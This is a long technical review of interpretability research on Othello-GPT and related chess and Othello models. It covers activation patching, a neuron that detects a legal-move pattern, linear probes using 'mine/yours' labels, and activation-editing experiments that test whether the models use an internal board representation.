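A neuron here is one of the 2,048 hidden units in a layer's MLP. It works like a hidden unit in the nonlinear probe, but uses a smoother version of the ReLU. Its output is how strongly it fires. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this output and adds the result to the residual stream.

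### Changing one move

Nanda first measured how much each layer contributed to the scores of legal moves, then studied attention patterns but learned little from them. He made progress with activation patching. In this method, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one detail and saves the activations. The experimenter then repeats one run, replacing a single activation with its value from the other. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the activation carries information about the detail that differs. Most of the model's other computation is the same in both runs, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

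Nanda wanted two games with similar boards and a few different moves, but changing a move in the middle of a game affects everything after it. So he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from H1 to G1. (His post numbers these squares from 0, as H0 and G0.) White makes move 30, so black moves next, and black could play C1 in the original game but not in the altered one. The model's score for C1 was accordingly high in the original game and low in the altered one, so Nanda could track that score.

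He first copied the outputs of whole layers. The MLPs in layers 1, 6 and 7 mattered a lot, the MLP in layer 5 and the attention heads in layer 8 mattered a little, and the rest didn't matter. He then tested single neurons. The model has more than 16,000, so he chose only those whose activations differed most between the runs.

Copying a neuron's activation from the altered run into the original run tests whether the model needs that neuron to give C1 a high score. No neuron was necessary. Copying in the other direction tests whether a neuron is enough to restore the score. Several neurons had a clear effect, and one restored about 75% of the difference by itself. Nanda calls it L5N1393, for neuron 1393 in layer 5 (the sixth layer, since numbering starts at 0).

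A neuron can be nearly sufficient without being necessary if the model has other routes to the same answer. Othello-GPT probably does, because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random activations and so encourages the model to develop backups. The neuron's direct contribution is also smaller than 75%, because part of the effect came through the last layer, where restoring L5N1393 weakened the neurons that had been lowering C1's score.

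### What the neuron responds to

To find out when L5N1393 fires, Nanda ran the model on 50 games, or about 3,000 positions, and took the 30 positions where the neuron fired most strongly. He averaged their boards, counting a black disc as +1, a white disc as −1 and an empty square as 0. Averaging hid the pattern because some boards had black on D2 and white on E3 while others had the reverse, so the values tended to cancel.

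Oddly, the neuron fired on alternate moves within a game, but on black's turns in some games and on white's in others. Nanda thinks this partly inspired him to reverse the colours on every other move before averaging. In the earlier notation, he multiplied each colour c by the turn p, which gives the relative colour r.

The new average was clear. D2 always held a disc of one player and E3 a disc of the other. In Nanda's first plot D2 had the value +1 and E3 had −1, but +1 meant the opponent's disc, because he hadn't yet seen the need for a sensible convention. The full condition, with the squares numbered from 1, is therefore:

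C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine.

The rules of Othello support this reading of the signs. The three squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so placing a disc on C1 traps the opponent's disc on D2 and flips it. The condition is enough to make C1 legal, and when the neuron fires, it strongly raises C1's score. If "mine" and "yours" were swapped, these three squares would not make the move legal.

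The condition also explains why the neuron fires on every other move as long as neither disc flips. With white on D2 and black on E3, the condition holds only on black's turns, or only on white's turns if the colours are swapped.

It probably also explains the effect of the changed move. G1, unlike H1, is on a diagonal with E3, so white's move to G1 could have flipped a black disc on E3. Black would then have had no disc at the far end of the line from C1.

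The neuron's behaviour has a consequence for the layers before it. Suppose it could read only the turn and the absolute colours of D2 and E3. When C1 is empty, it would have to separate these four cases:

| About to move | D2 | E3 | Should the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | black | yes |
| White | black | white | yes |
| White | white | black | no |
| Black | black | white | no |

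No weighted sum can put both "yes" rows above both "no" rows, for the same reason that a single linear probe fails with absolute labels. So some earlier part of the model must already have combined the turn with the colours.

That is strong evidence about one line of three squares, but it doesn't show that the model stores the relative colour of every square. An earlier neuron might have recognized part of this line without the model recording who owns D2. Nanda looked at the ten most active neurons in each layer, and only a few others showed a clear pattern when he reversed the colours.

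Even for L5N1393, the condition is incomplete. When Nanda plotted the neuron's activations, nearly all the high ones came from positions with this line, but the neuron stayed inactive in some positions that had it. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D2, which makes no sense if D2 is already filled.

### From the neuron to the probe

Nanda wrote down his guess straight away: "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". In the same note, he suggested that the distinction between black and white doesn't matter to the model, and that training one probe across both players' turns creates a problem only a nonlinear probe can fix. He was thinking of the "next" and "previous" player at this point. Olah later pointed out that "my" and "their" colour was a cleaner way to put it.

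His instinct was to check many more neurons first, but he went straight to training a linear probe because the idea would matter a lot if it was true, and because he was late for work. He trained separate probes for black's and white's turns because relabelling the boards seemed like more trouble to code. The core results took about 20 hours over two and a half days, and the write-up took much longer.

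The probe covered all 64 squares, and its near-perfect accuracy confirmed the guess based on the neuron. Nanda also used the probe as a second way to interpret L5N1393. The neuron's input weights pointed along the probe's directions for the same three conditions, and he estimated that those directions accounted for 64% of the neuron's input.

### Heads that follow one player's moves

Nanda had earlier noticed attention heads that attended only to every other move, but he didn't recognize this as a hint. Nanda and colleagues later described two kinds of these heads. One attends only to moves by the player about to move, and the other only to the opponent's moves. They list two heads of the first kind and three of the second in the first layer.

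Hazineh and colleagues found both kinds of head in the model they trained themselves, and even in a model with a single layer. In their eight-layer model, the two kinds made up 62.5% of the heads in layer 1, nearly all of them in layers 3 and 4, and about a quarter in layers 7 and 8. They write that layers 1 to 4 contain only these two kinds, but their table puts over a third of layer 1 and a quarter of layer 2 in a category called "other". The categories are rough, but heads of these two kinds are concentrated in the layers where the probes with relative labels improve most.

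Attention heads can build relative colour without working out whether any disc is black or white. A head scores each earlier move by multiplying numbers at the current place in the move list by numbers at the earlier place. Let p be the turn after the current move and p′ the turn after the earlier one, with +1 for one player and −1 for the other. The product p × p′ is +1 if the same player made both moves and −1 otherwise. A linear probe can't multiply the two signs in this way. The player who made the current move is the opponent of the player about to move, so a head that gives higher scores when the product is +1 attends to the opponent's moves. A head that gives higher scores when it is −1 attends to the moves of the player about to move.

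Each head then only needs to copy the squares it attends to, with the label "mine" or "yours" attached. Take the opening from the previous section, with E3 for black, F5 for white and D6 for black:

| Latest move | About to move | Squares labelled "mine" | Squares labelled "yours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | white | none yet | E3 |
| F5 | black | E3 | F5 |
| D6 | white | F5 | E3, D6 |

E3's label can change after every move because the heads sort all the moves afresh at each place in the list.

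He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced this sorting in a smaller Othello model with six layers and a width of 128. They split the activations into a large set of learned directions and calculated how much each pair of directions added to an attention score. For one second-layer head that attends to the opponent's moves, the biggest contributions came from the vectors for places in the move list and from directions for the colour that made a move. So this model does represent the colour of the player who made each move, or equivalently whose turn it was. It uses that colour to sort the moves, but the labels it passes on are relative.

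Sorting the moves shows only who placed each disc, and the model also has to account for flips. In one example, He and colleagues found an MLP in the second layer that combined three moves along a line, made by alternating players, and marked the middle disc as flipped. In the third layer, one head copied labels unchanged from two moves earlier, when the same player had moved. Another took labels from the opponent's previous move and swapped "mine" and "yours". This swap is only a change of sign, which a head can make with a negative weight. He and colleagues chose these examples by hand and don't claim that the whole model works this way.

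Othello-GPT itself has cruder rules for flips. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) links to a case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, which follows a neuron in the second layer. The neuron fires when a player has just moved to a certain edge square and the next two squares in the column are filled. It then pushes the next three squares towards "yours". This makes sense for both colours because any disc that has just flipped belongs to the opponent of the player about to move.

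But the rule can be wrong, because the move might have flipped discs along another line. In 7 of the 50 games in the study, the neuron fired even though at least one of the two squares should have been "mine", and later layers corrected the mistake. In the position where the study began, the rule explained only 20–25% of the model's switch from uncertainty to "yours" on one square.

An attention pattern shows which moves a head attends to, but not what information it passes on from them. The first-layer heads that Nanda and colleagues describe also help to mark squares as filled, which doesn't depend on who played there. A head that attends to one player's moves could do this without passing on any information about colour. The pattern therefore fits relative labels well but doesn't prove that the model uses them.

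### Rules for nearly half a layer

Lin and colleagues later searched the whole model and found many neurons like L5N1393. They counted 1,036 lines of discs that can make a move legal, each consisting of one or more opposing discs with the player's own disc at the end. Labelling discs as black or white, instead of as the player's or the opponent's, would double that count. They found 610 neurons whose firing matched a group of these lines almost perfectly. Neurons in layers 5 to 7 that each responded to lines for a single move covered 75.2% of all the lines.

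In November 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended the search with decision trees. The researchers trained a tree for each neuron on 6,000 games. Each tree predicts how strongly its neuron fires from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions could cover whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which square a player had just filled, and which discs had just flipped. The paths that end in strong firing can be written as rules. The paper's example of a rule to search for is the condition Nanda found for L5N1393.

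In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values. The trees therefore captured most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions.

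A finer test asked whether the neurons for one line matter only for that line. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two lines that could make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first. They then compared positions where only the first line was present with positions where only the second was:

| Effect of switching off the neurons for the first line | Only the first line present | Only the second line present |
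|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, without the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The damage was greater where expected, but the move rarely lost nearly all of its probability. The researchers conclude that the model also finds legal moves in ways their rules miss. Their trees also can't capture a rule that depends on five or more conditions, or a computation spread over many neurons.

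The study's success is only limited evidence about labels, because the researchers supplied the relative labels themselves and didn't test black and white for comparison. Trees that use absolute labels, without whose turn it is as an input, should do badly on a neuron like L5N1393, which fires on only one player's turns for any given pair of colours on D2 and E3. But if the trees could also test whose turn it is, four tests would be just enough to express Nanda's condition in black and white. A fair comparison would give both sets of trees whose turn it is as an input and measure which set needs fewer tests, especially for longer lines.

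## What editing the activations showed

A probe with 99.6% accuracy shows that the activations contain the board state, but the model might not use it to choose moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a probe might rely on information the model never uses, and this is possible even with a linear probe.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) gives an example of a board that a probe can read but the model seems not to use. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on a version of Othello in which discs never flip. Every game then fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square, and the model never needed to represent the two separately. A linear probe read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network. But when the researchers edited the activations to change one disc's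 colour, the model kept predicting the moves of the original board.

### How to score an edit

An edit, or intervention, is meant to make the model's activations encode a different state for one square. The model then finishes its computation, and the experimenter checks whether the moves it predicts are legal on the new board.

After the earlier opening, in which black plays E3 and white plays F5, black can play C6, D6, E6, F6 or G6. If the disc on D4 were white instead of black, the legal moves would be C4, C5, C6, E6 and G6. D6 and F6 would no longer be legal because both require a black disc on D4, while C4 and C5 would become legal because they would flip D4.

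Li and colleagues count the legal moves on the edited board, N, and take the model's N most probable moves. They add up the false positives (illegal moves in the top N) and the false negatives (legal moves not in the top N). If an edit of D4 had no effect, the model would make four errors, with D6 and F6 as false positives and C4 and C5 as false negatives.

Both lists contain N moves, so each illegal move in the top N leaves out a legal one, and errors come in pairs. With an average of 0.12 errors, the model therefore made a mistake in at most 6% of positions. The measure is lenient in one respect, because it counts a newly legal move as correct even if its probability is low, as long as it ranks above the illegal moves.

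Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 cases, each with a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. The edited board could arise in legal play in only half of them. The white disc on D4 makes an unreachable board, because each player always has three discs after two moves. Unreachable boards test whether the model can work out moves for positions unlike any in its training data.

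### Edits through the nonlinear probe

Training a probe changes its weights to fit the activations. For their edits, Li and colleagues kept the weights of the nonlinear probe fixed and changed the activations until the probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss with respect to x)

The loss measures how far the probe's prediction is from the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. Only the activations at the latest move were edited, starting with layer 4's output. The model then computed layer 5 from the edited activations, layer 5's output was edited, and the process continued up to layer 8.

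The researchers repeated the edit in later layers because the activations at earlier moves still held information about the original board, which attention heads could bring back. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but the probe's output returned to the old colour after layer 6. The change persisted once they repeated the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing a single layer also had an effect, though a weaker one.

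The starting layer mattered too. An edit that starts too early changes activations that don't yet represent the board reliably, and one that starts too late leaves too few layers to compute moves from the new board. Starting after layer 4 gave the best results, with average errors of 0.12 on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. So the model predicted exactly the right set of moves for at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones, which it can't have done by recalling positions from training.

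Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares matter for a particular move. They flipped each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If a move would flip several discs in a line, only the first of them mattered. This fits the rules, because when the second disc changes sides, the first is still trapped between two discs of the player's colour and the move stays legal.

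### Edits with a single direction

Nanda's first edits, in March 2023, changed one number. He took the direction that his linear probe used to tell "mine" from "yours" on a given square, measured how far the activations lay along it, and reversed the sign. If u is that direction, with length one, the edit is

x′ = x − (1 + k)(u·x)u

where k is a scale that he varied from 0 to 16. With k = 1 the edit simply changes the sign. He made this change once, usually after layer 5, and left the later layers alone.

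Nanda's first attempt worked with a scale of k = 1, but others needed a different scale, and one worked only when he moved the edit to layer 4. Flipping two discs at once had a weaker and less reliable effect. The model also tended to give newly legal moves lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along. Nanda considers the editing experiments the weakest part of his investigation because he had only case studies and no systematic benchmark.

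Nanda and colleagues provided one that September, with 1,000 test cases and the same error count as Li and colleagues. Their edit adds a vector to the activations at every layer:

x′ = x + αw

Here w is the direction the linear probe learned for the square's new label, and α again sets the strength. To flip an opponent's disc, they added the direction for "mine". They also tried erasing discs, which Li and colleagues had not tested, by adding the direction for "empty".

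| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit, nonlinear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | not tested |
| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

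The two methods did about equally well at flipping, since the difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is about 20 wrong moves in 1,000 positions. But the linear edit is much simpler. It doesn't require calculating a gradient for each position, and the direction for "mine" on a given square and layer is the same whether black or white is about to move.

The linear edit did better at erasing discs, but part of this may come from a shortcut. Nanda expects the direction for "empty" on a square to overlap with the direction that raises the score for playing there, since a filled square is never legal. Adding the "empty" direction in the last layer could then raise that move's score without any further computation. The shortcut can't explain changes in the legality of other squares, and it doesn't apply to flipping, which leaves the edited square filled.

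Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that the model may still use information from earlier layers, or may repair its computation after an edit. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the all-layer edit and warn that it "may over-intervene", that is, push the activations too far.

Editing the activations at one layer can be enough to make the predictions largely match the edited board, at least in the model that Brodjian and colleagues trained on standard Othello. They made the smallest change that would give the linear probe the desired reading, rather than adding a vector of fixed strength at every layer. They scored edits from −1, when the predictions match the original board, to +1, when they match the edited board. The best single edit scored +0.82.

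These edits worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 on. Hazineh and colleagues also conclude that their model develops and uses the board state about halfway through its layers. In Othello-GPT, linear probes are most accurate after layer 7, so the layer where the board is easiest to read is not necessarily one where editing it affects the predicted moves.

### Why the first edits could not settle the question

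In 2022, the gradient edits seemed to support nonlinear storage because they worked. If the nonlinear probe had been computing the colours itself, an edit that changed the probe's output might not have affected the model's moves. But the model responded with moves that fit the edited board, which suggested that it stored the board in the form the probe read. Nanda had expected the model to store simpler features linearly, yet he writes that the edits "felt like moderate evidence for the non-linear representation".

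However, the gradient passes back through the probe to its input activations. If the probe combines two linear features, the edit changes those two features. The derivation below follows from the earlier formula c = p × r and is not in either team's paper.

Suppose the activations x hold one disc's relative colour r along a direction u, and the turn p along a direction t. Both directions have length one and are perpendicular. Here r and p can take any value, and their signs have the same meaning as before. A probe that multiplies them gives black a score over white of

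s = (u·x)(t·x) = r × p

and the gradient of this score is

∇s = pu + rt

To turn a black disc white, an edit must lower s. A small step of size η against the gradient changes the two features as follows:

r becomes r − ηp

p becomes p − ηr

If black is about to move, a black disc has a positive r, and since p is also positive, the step towards white lowers r towards "yours". If white is about to move, r and p are both negative, and the step raises r towards "mine". Both changes are correct, because a white disc belongs to the opponent on black's turn and to the player about to move on white's. The factor p in the gradient gives the step the right sign in each case, so an experimenter can make relative edits using a probe with absolute labels.

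The change in p is a side effect that pushes the activations towards the other player's turn. This is another way to make the probe output "white", because a disc still encoded as "mine" is white when it is white's turn.

Which sign changes depends on how strongly the activations hold each feature. With very small steps, r² and p² fall by equal amounts until the smaller one reaches zero. That feature then changes sign, and the other one starts to recover. The table follows a black disc on black's turn for two sets of starting values:

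| Stage of the edit | Turn held more strongly | Colour held more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Start: the probe answers "black" | r = 1, p = 2 | r = 2, p = 1 |
| The probe is undecided | r = 0, p = 1.7 | r = 1.7, p = 0 |
| The probe is equally sure of "white" | r = −1, p = 2 | r = 2, p = −1 |

When the activations encode the turn more strongly than the disc's relative colour, the edit flips the relative colour and ends with the turn unchanged, so its overall effect is the same as that of a linear edit along u. When they encode the colour more strongly, the edit reverses the turn and leaves the disc's owner unchanged.

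Reversing the turn should not produce the right moves. If the later layers use only relative colours and empty squares, the predicted moves would stay the same. If they also use the turn to work out who owns each disc, "mine" and "yours" could switch across the whole board, which would cause far more than 0.12 errors. So if the probe did multiply the two features, the low error count suggests that the edits mostly changed the relative colour. They could also have changed the turn if the later layers did not use it.

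A real probe has ReLU units instead of an exact product, which can make the split more extreme. The four-unit probe described earlier scores black as |p + r| and white as |p − r|. If p is larger than r in size, the difference between these scores is 2r on black's turn and −2r on white's, so the gradient has no turn part. If r is larger, the gradient has no colour part. A trained probe with many hidden units could fall anywhere between these cases.

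Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes to the probe's output on other squares. This could discourage the side effect of reversing the turn, which would change the output for every disc on the board. With edits starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without a penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with penalties of different strengths, so the penalty didn't clearly help. This is consistent with edits that barely affect the turn, but also with edits that change the turn in a way the later layers don't use.

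Neither team reports how much of the gradient lies along each direction, and it may be that no one has measured this. Brodjian and colleagues also made gradient edits, but they trained their nonlinear probe on relative labels, so it didn't have to combine colour with turn. Measuring the split should be easy with the published model. A researcher could calculate the gradient for each benchmark case, split it into a part along the relative-colour direction, a part along the turn direction and a remainder, and repeat the edit with each part alone. If the exclusive-or account is right, the relative-colour part should produce nearly all of the edit's effect.

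The gradient edits would therefore succeed whether the model stored colours nonlinearly or the probe multiplied two linear features. The 2023 edits are more informative because they add a direction that doesn't depend on the current position. If the model stored colours nonlinearly, there would be no obvious reason for the same direction to flip a disc correctly in so many positions.

### Other information that affects the moves

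The edits show that the relative-colour directions influence the model's moves, but other information in the activations could also influence them. Nanda and colleagues found one candidate, which is information about which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe identified these discs with an F1 score of up to 97% (F1 penalises both missed flips and false alarms). For a disc that had just flipped, the researchers then subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square, to make the model predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

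This may not be a separate influence. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so the "flipped" direction could overlap with the "yours" direction. Subtracting it would then partly repeat the ordinary colour edit.

The end of the game gives stronger evidence that the model can find legal moves in other ways. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which the linear probe got all 64 squares right. They also applied the model's final linear map to the activations after each layer to find the first one at which the top N moves were all legal. If the model always computed the board before selecting moves, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves.

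From about move 30, the model's predicted moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than its board state, and more often so towards the end of the game. Requiring all 64 squares to be right is strict, since a move's legality depends on only a few of them, but the pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares, or only those needed to make the legal moves playable.

Simple cues may be enough to find a legal move late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be legal. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model might combine emptiness with cues such as whether a square is on the edge or has the player's discs around it. Even when they applied the final map to the first layer's output, the top move was illegal only 21.5% of the time over whole games, compared with 85.6% for a random network.

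Editing the board still works late in the game. On 1,000 positions after move 30, the linear edits reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model made a mistake in at most 5.6% of these positions. If the model gets the moves right before it gets the board right as often as Nanda and colleagues describe, the edits must also work in many of the positions where this happens.

They suggest that the model may have several circuits for finding legal moves, only some of which use the board. Alternatively, the early layers may make a rough choice from simple cues, which later layers refine using the board. To compare these explanations, a researcher could take endgame positions where the model gets the moves right in an earlier layer than the board, and edit the board state once in a middle layer. If the later layers refine the early choice, the moves should change to fit the edited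 board. If a separate circuit can produce the moves by itself, some of the original moves should keep their high scores even though they are no longer legal.

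## Repeated and extended tests in other models

Most of the evidence so far comes from the network that Li and colleagues published in 2022. Other researchers have since trained smaller and larger Othello models, tried the same methods on chess and run new tests on the original network.

### Readable but not steerable

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads, using more than 20 million random legal games. The gap between absolute and relative labels reappeared in their largest model. The smallest model, with one layer and one head, still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time.

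Linear probes with relative labels also worked on the small models. After the first layer, accuracy was about the same in models with one, four and eight layers, so accuracy in the one-layer models was near 91%. If the probe makes no mistakes about empty squares, it gets about 83% of the disc colours right.

The researchers then tested whether each model uses this board to choose moves. They took a position and two possible next moves, A and B. After move B, they changed the activations at one layer until the linear probe's output matched the board that move A would have produced. If the model relies on the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should become more like its scores after move A. The researchers compared the scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, and averaged the result over 50 games.

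The edits failed in the one-layer models. They worked about as well in a model with four layers and a single head as in the largest model. In the largest model, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They failed in the last two layers, although the probe is close to its most accurate there.

Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the one-layer models contain the board but don't use it. The edit could also have failed because of where they made it. After a model's only layer, only the final linear map from activations to move scores remains. That map can add up evidence from different squares, but it can't compute whether any one complete line makes a move legal. The layer's MLP could already have used the board to score the moves, and a later edit would be too late to affect that computation. Editing the activations between the attention heads and the MLP would be a fairer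 test.

Late edits in the eight-layer model may fail for a similar reason. The residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers added unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can still read the board after the model has finished using it.

### Chess, with the turn held fixed

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a representation of the board in models trained on human games. Probes had done poorly on the Othello championship model, and he suspected that its dataset was too small. He used chess instead because 16 million games were available from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many. He trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer model to predict the next character in written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively.

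A chess square has 13 possible states, because it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece from either side. The best linear probes got 99.1% of the squares right in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in networks with random weights.

Karvonen adopted relative labels from Nanda and colleagues, so his probes distinguished "my pawn" from "opponent's pawn". He also trained separate probes for white's moves and black's moves. Relative labels don't require this, although he writes that they do, since Nanda and colleagues trained one probe on both turns. Because he separated the turns, his results can't test the choice of labels. On white's moves, "my pawn" and "white pawn" refer to the same pieces, so absolute labels would have given the same accuracy. The chess board is linearly decodable, but it is still unknown whether a single probe trained on both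 turns would fail with absolute labels.

Linear probes for absolute colour might do less badly in chess than in Othello, because the symmetry behind relative labels is weaker in chess. In Othello, swapping the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. In chess, the board would also have to be flipped top to bottom, because white and black pawns move in opposite directions. A pawn on E4 labelled "mine" can advance to E5 if white is about to move, but to E3 if black is. Representing both players' positions in the same way is therefore less useful to a chess model.

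Karvonen also edited the models' internal representation of the board. In each of 5,000 positions, he chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square from the model's activations. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The share of legal moves rose from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller model and from 40.5% to 92.0% in the larger one. Some of this gain could come from lowering the scores for the missing piece's moves. But Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving onto the emptied square, which requires the model to treat that square as free.

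Those results come from edits at several layers. When he edited the smaller model at only one layer, the share of legal moves depended heavily on which layer it was:

| Edited layer | Legal moves on the edited board | Change from no edit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
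| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing after layer 8 did hardly any better than the 41.0% without an edit. Editing after layers 1 and 2 did worse than no edit, which suggests that it damaged the model's computation instead of removing a piece. As in Othello, edits worked best in the middle layers.

In Karvonen's other experiment, changing the labels made the benefit of training much clearer. He first trained a linear probe to predict the white player's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Its average error was 150 points, not far below the 215 points for a probe on a network with random weights. Most ratings in his data fell between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe could stay fairly close. He then changed the task to telling players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the larger model got 90.5% right, against 69.3% for the random network.

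### Comparing models without board labels

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to probing altogether. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a model arranges information as a whole, so probes miss properties such as the spatial relations between squares. They compare models with each other instead.

They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

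To compare two models, the researchers give both the same partial games and take the activations from their last layers. Without using board labels, they then look for a linear map that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. In the supervised version, they train the map on matching positions from 1,000 games. The unsupervised version starts without matching positions. Instead, the researchers train a second network to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, while training the map to make them indistinguishable.

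The average cosine similarity between the aligned activations ranged from 69.2% to 93.1% with matching positions, and from 72.6% to 97.2% without them. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. Their abstract also reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but the similarities only measure how well two models match each other and don't show whether either matches a board.

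These comparisons also call for caution because they used models trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training, the models still chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time on random games. They resembled one another before they had learned the rules well, so the resemblance could come from something simpler than the board state, such as the length of the game or which squares are filled.

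For Bart and Mistral on random games, the similarity was 79.1% with matching positions and 97.2% without them, which is odd because matching positions should make the task easier. A high score might therefore partly reflect a large component that all the activations share, whatever the position. Untrained models would be a useful baseline here too.

The method aligns the models without labels, but a researcher must still choose labels to describe what the models have in common. Two models would align well whether both stored relative colours or both stored absolute ones, so the score can't distinguish these cases. It might show that one model stored relative colours and the other absolute ones, because converting between them requires multiplying by the turn, which a linear map can't do. Finding out which kind of colour a model stores still requires comparing its activations with a labelled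 board.

### Looking for a second copy

The earlier probes might also have missed a second copy of the board in the same model. The removal test in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* is evidence against a second copy, because a new linear probe scored only 33% after the first probe's directions were removed. Always answering "empty" would score higher, but 33% would make sense if it is an average that gives equal weight to the accuracy for mine, yours and empty, since any constant answer would then score one in three.

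The new probe used relative labels again, and the paper reports no removal test with absolute labels. If the model kept a second copy of the board state, encoded as black and white, the new probe would not detect it, because relative colour is also a product of two signs (r = p × c).

Ordinary linear probes score poorly when squares are labeled black or white, which is already evidence against a linear copy of the board in those terms. A nonlinear copy is harder to rule out because neither test could detect it.

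A variation on the removal test would address that possibility and also show what information the nonlinear probes of 2022 used. A researcher could remove the relative-colour directions and then train a new nonlinear probe with absolute labels. If the original nonlinear probe combined relative colour with the turn, the new one should be much worse at telling black from white. If it did just as well, the activations would also have to encode the colours in some other form.

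### Separating squares from colours

An ordinary linear probe learns a separate set of 512 weights for every combination of square and label, as if "D5 is mine" had nothing to do with "D5 is empty" or "D6 is mine". Lee and colleagues built a probe in which these combinations share parts. They call it a tensor product representation probe. It calculates the score for square s and label c as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

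Here r_s is a list of 52 numbers that the probe learns for the square, and f_c is a pair of numbers that it learns for the label. B is a 52 × 2 table that the probe computes from the 512 activations with a linear map. B changes with the position, while r_s and f_c stay fixed.

To read D5, the probe uses D5's 52 numbers as weights and adds up the rows of B, which leaves two numbers. Suppose they are 1 and −1. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The probe multiplies them by the pair for each label and adds the results:

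| Label | Label's pair | Score for D5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −1, 0 | −1 |
| Mine | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Yours | 1, −1 | 2 |

"Yours" has the highest score, so the probe classifies D5 as holding an opponent's disc. For D6, the probe would use the same B and label pairs but D6's list.

The map from activations to B has 53,248 weights, the squares use 3,328 numbers and the labels use six, for a total of 56,582. The ordinary linear probe uses 98,304, and both probes reach 99% accuracy.

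Multiplying the parts together gives an ordinary set of 512 weights for each square and label. Lee and colleagues compared these weights with those of linear probes trained separately. The match was almost perfect when each square had a list of 64 numbers, but a probe of that size can reproduce any linear probe. The match was still close with lists of 56 numbers, which are generally too short to reproduce a linear probe exactly.

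The new probe is still linear, because its scores are weighted sums of the activations, but its weights are restricted. It would fail with absolute labels for the same reason the earlier linear probes did. Lee and colleagues used relative labels throughout.

To check whether any method of compressing the linear probe would do as well, they also tried truncated singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress its weights. It reached only 85% accuracy with the same number of parameters as the factored probe, and needed about 50% more to reach 99%. This comparison favours the factored probe, because its parameters were trained to predict the board, while the compression only approximates the original weights as closely as possible. A fairer comparison would be with a probe trained from the start under the same size limit.

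The lists for the squares give more direct evidence of structure. About 60% of the lists most similar to each square's belonged to squares next to it on the board. The researchers also trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations that gave each combination of square and label a random vector. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in similarity for Othello-GPT, but only 24% for the artificial activations. The model's activations therefore reflect the board's layout more than the probe's design and the typical positions alone would produce. This comparison measures the spatial structure that Yuan and Søgaard wanted to find, although it uses a probe.

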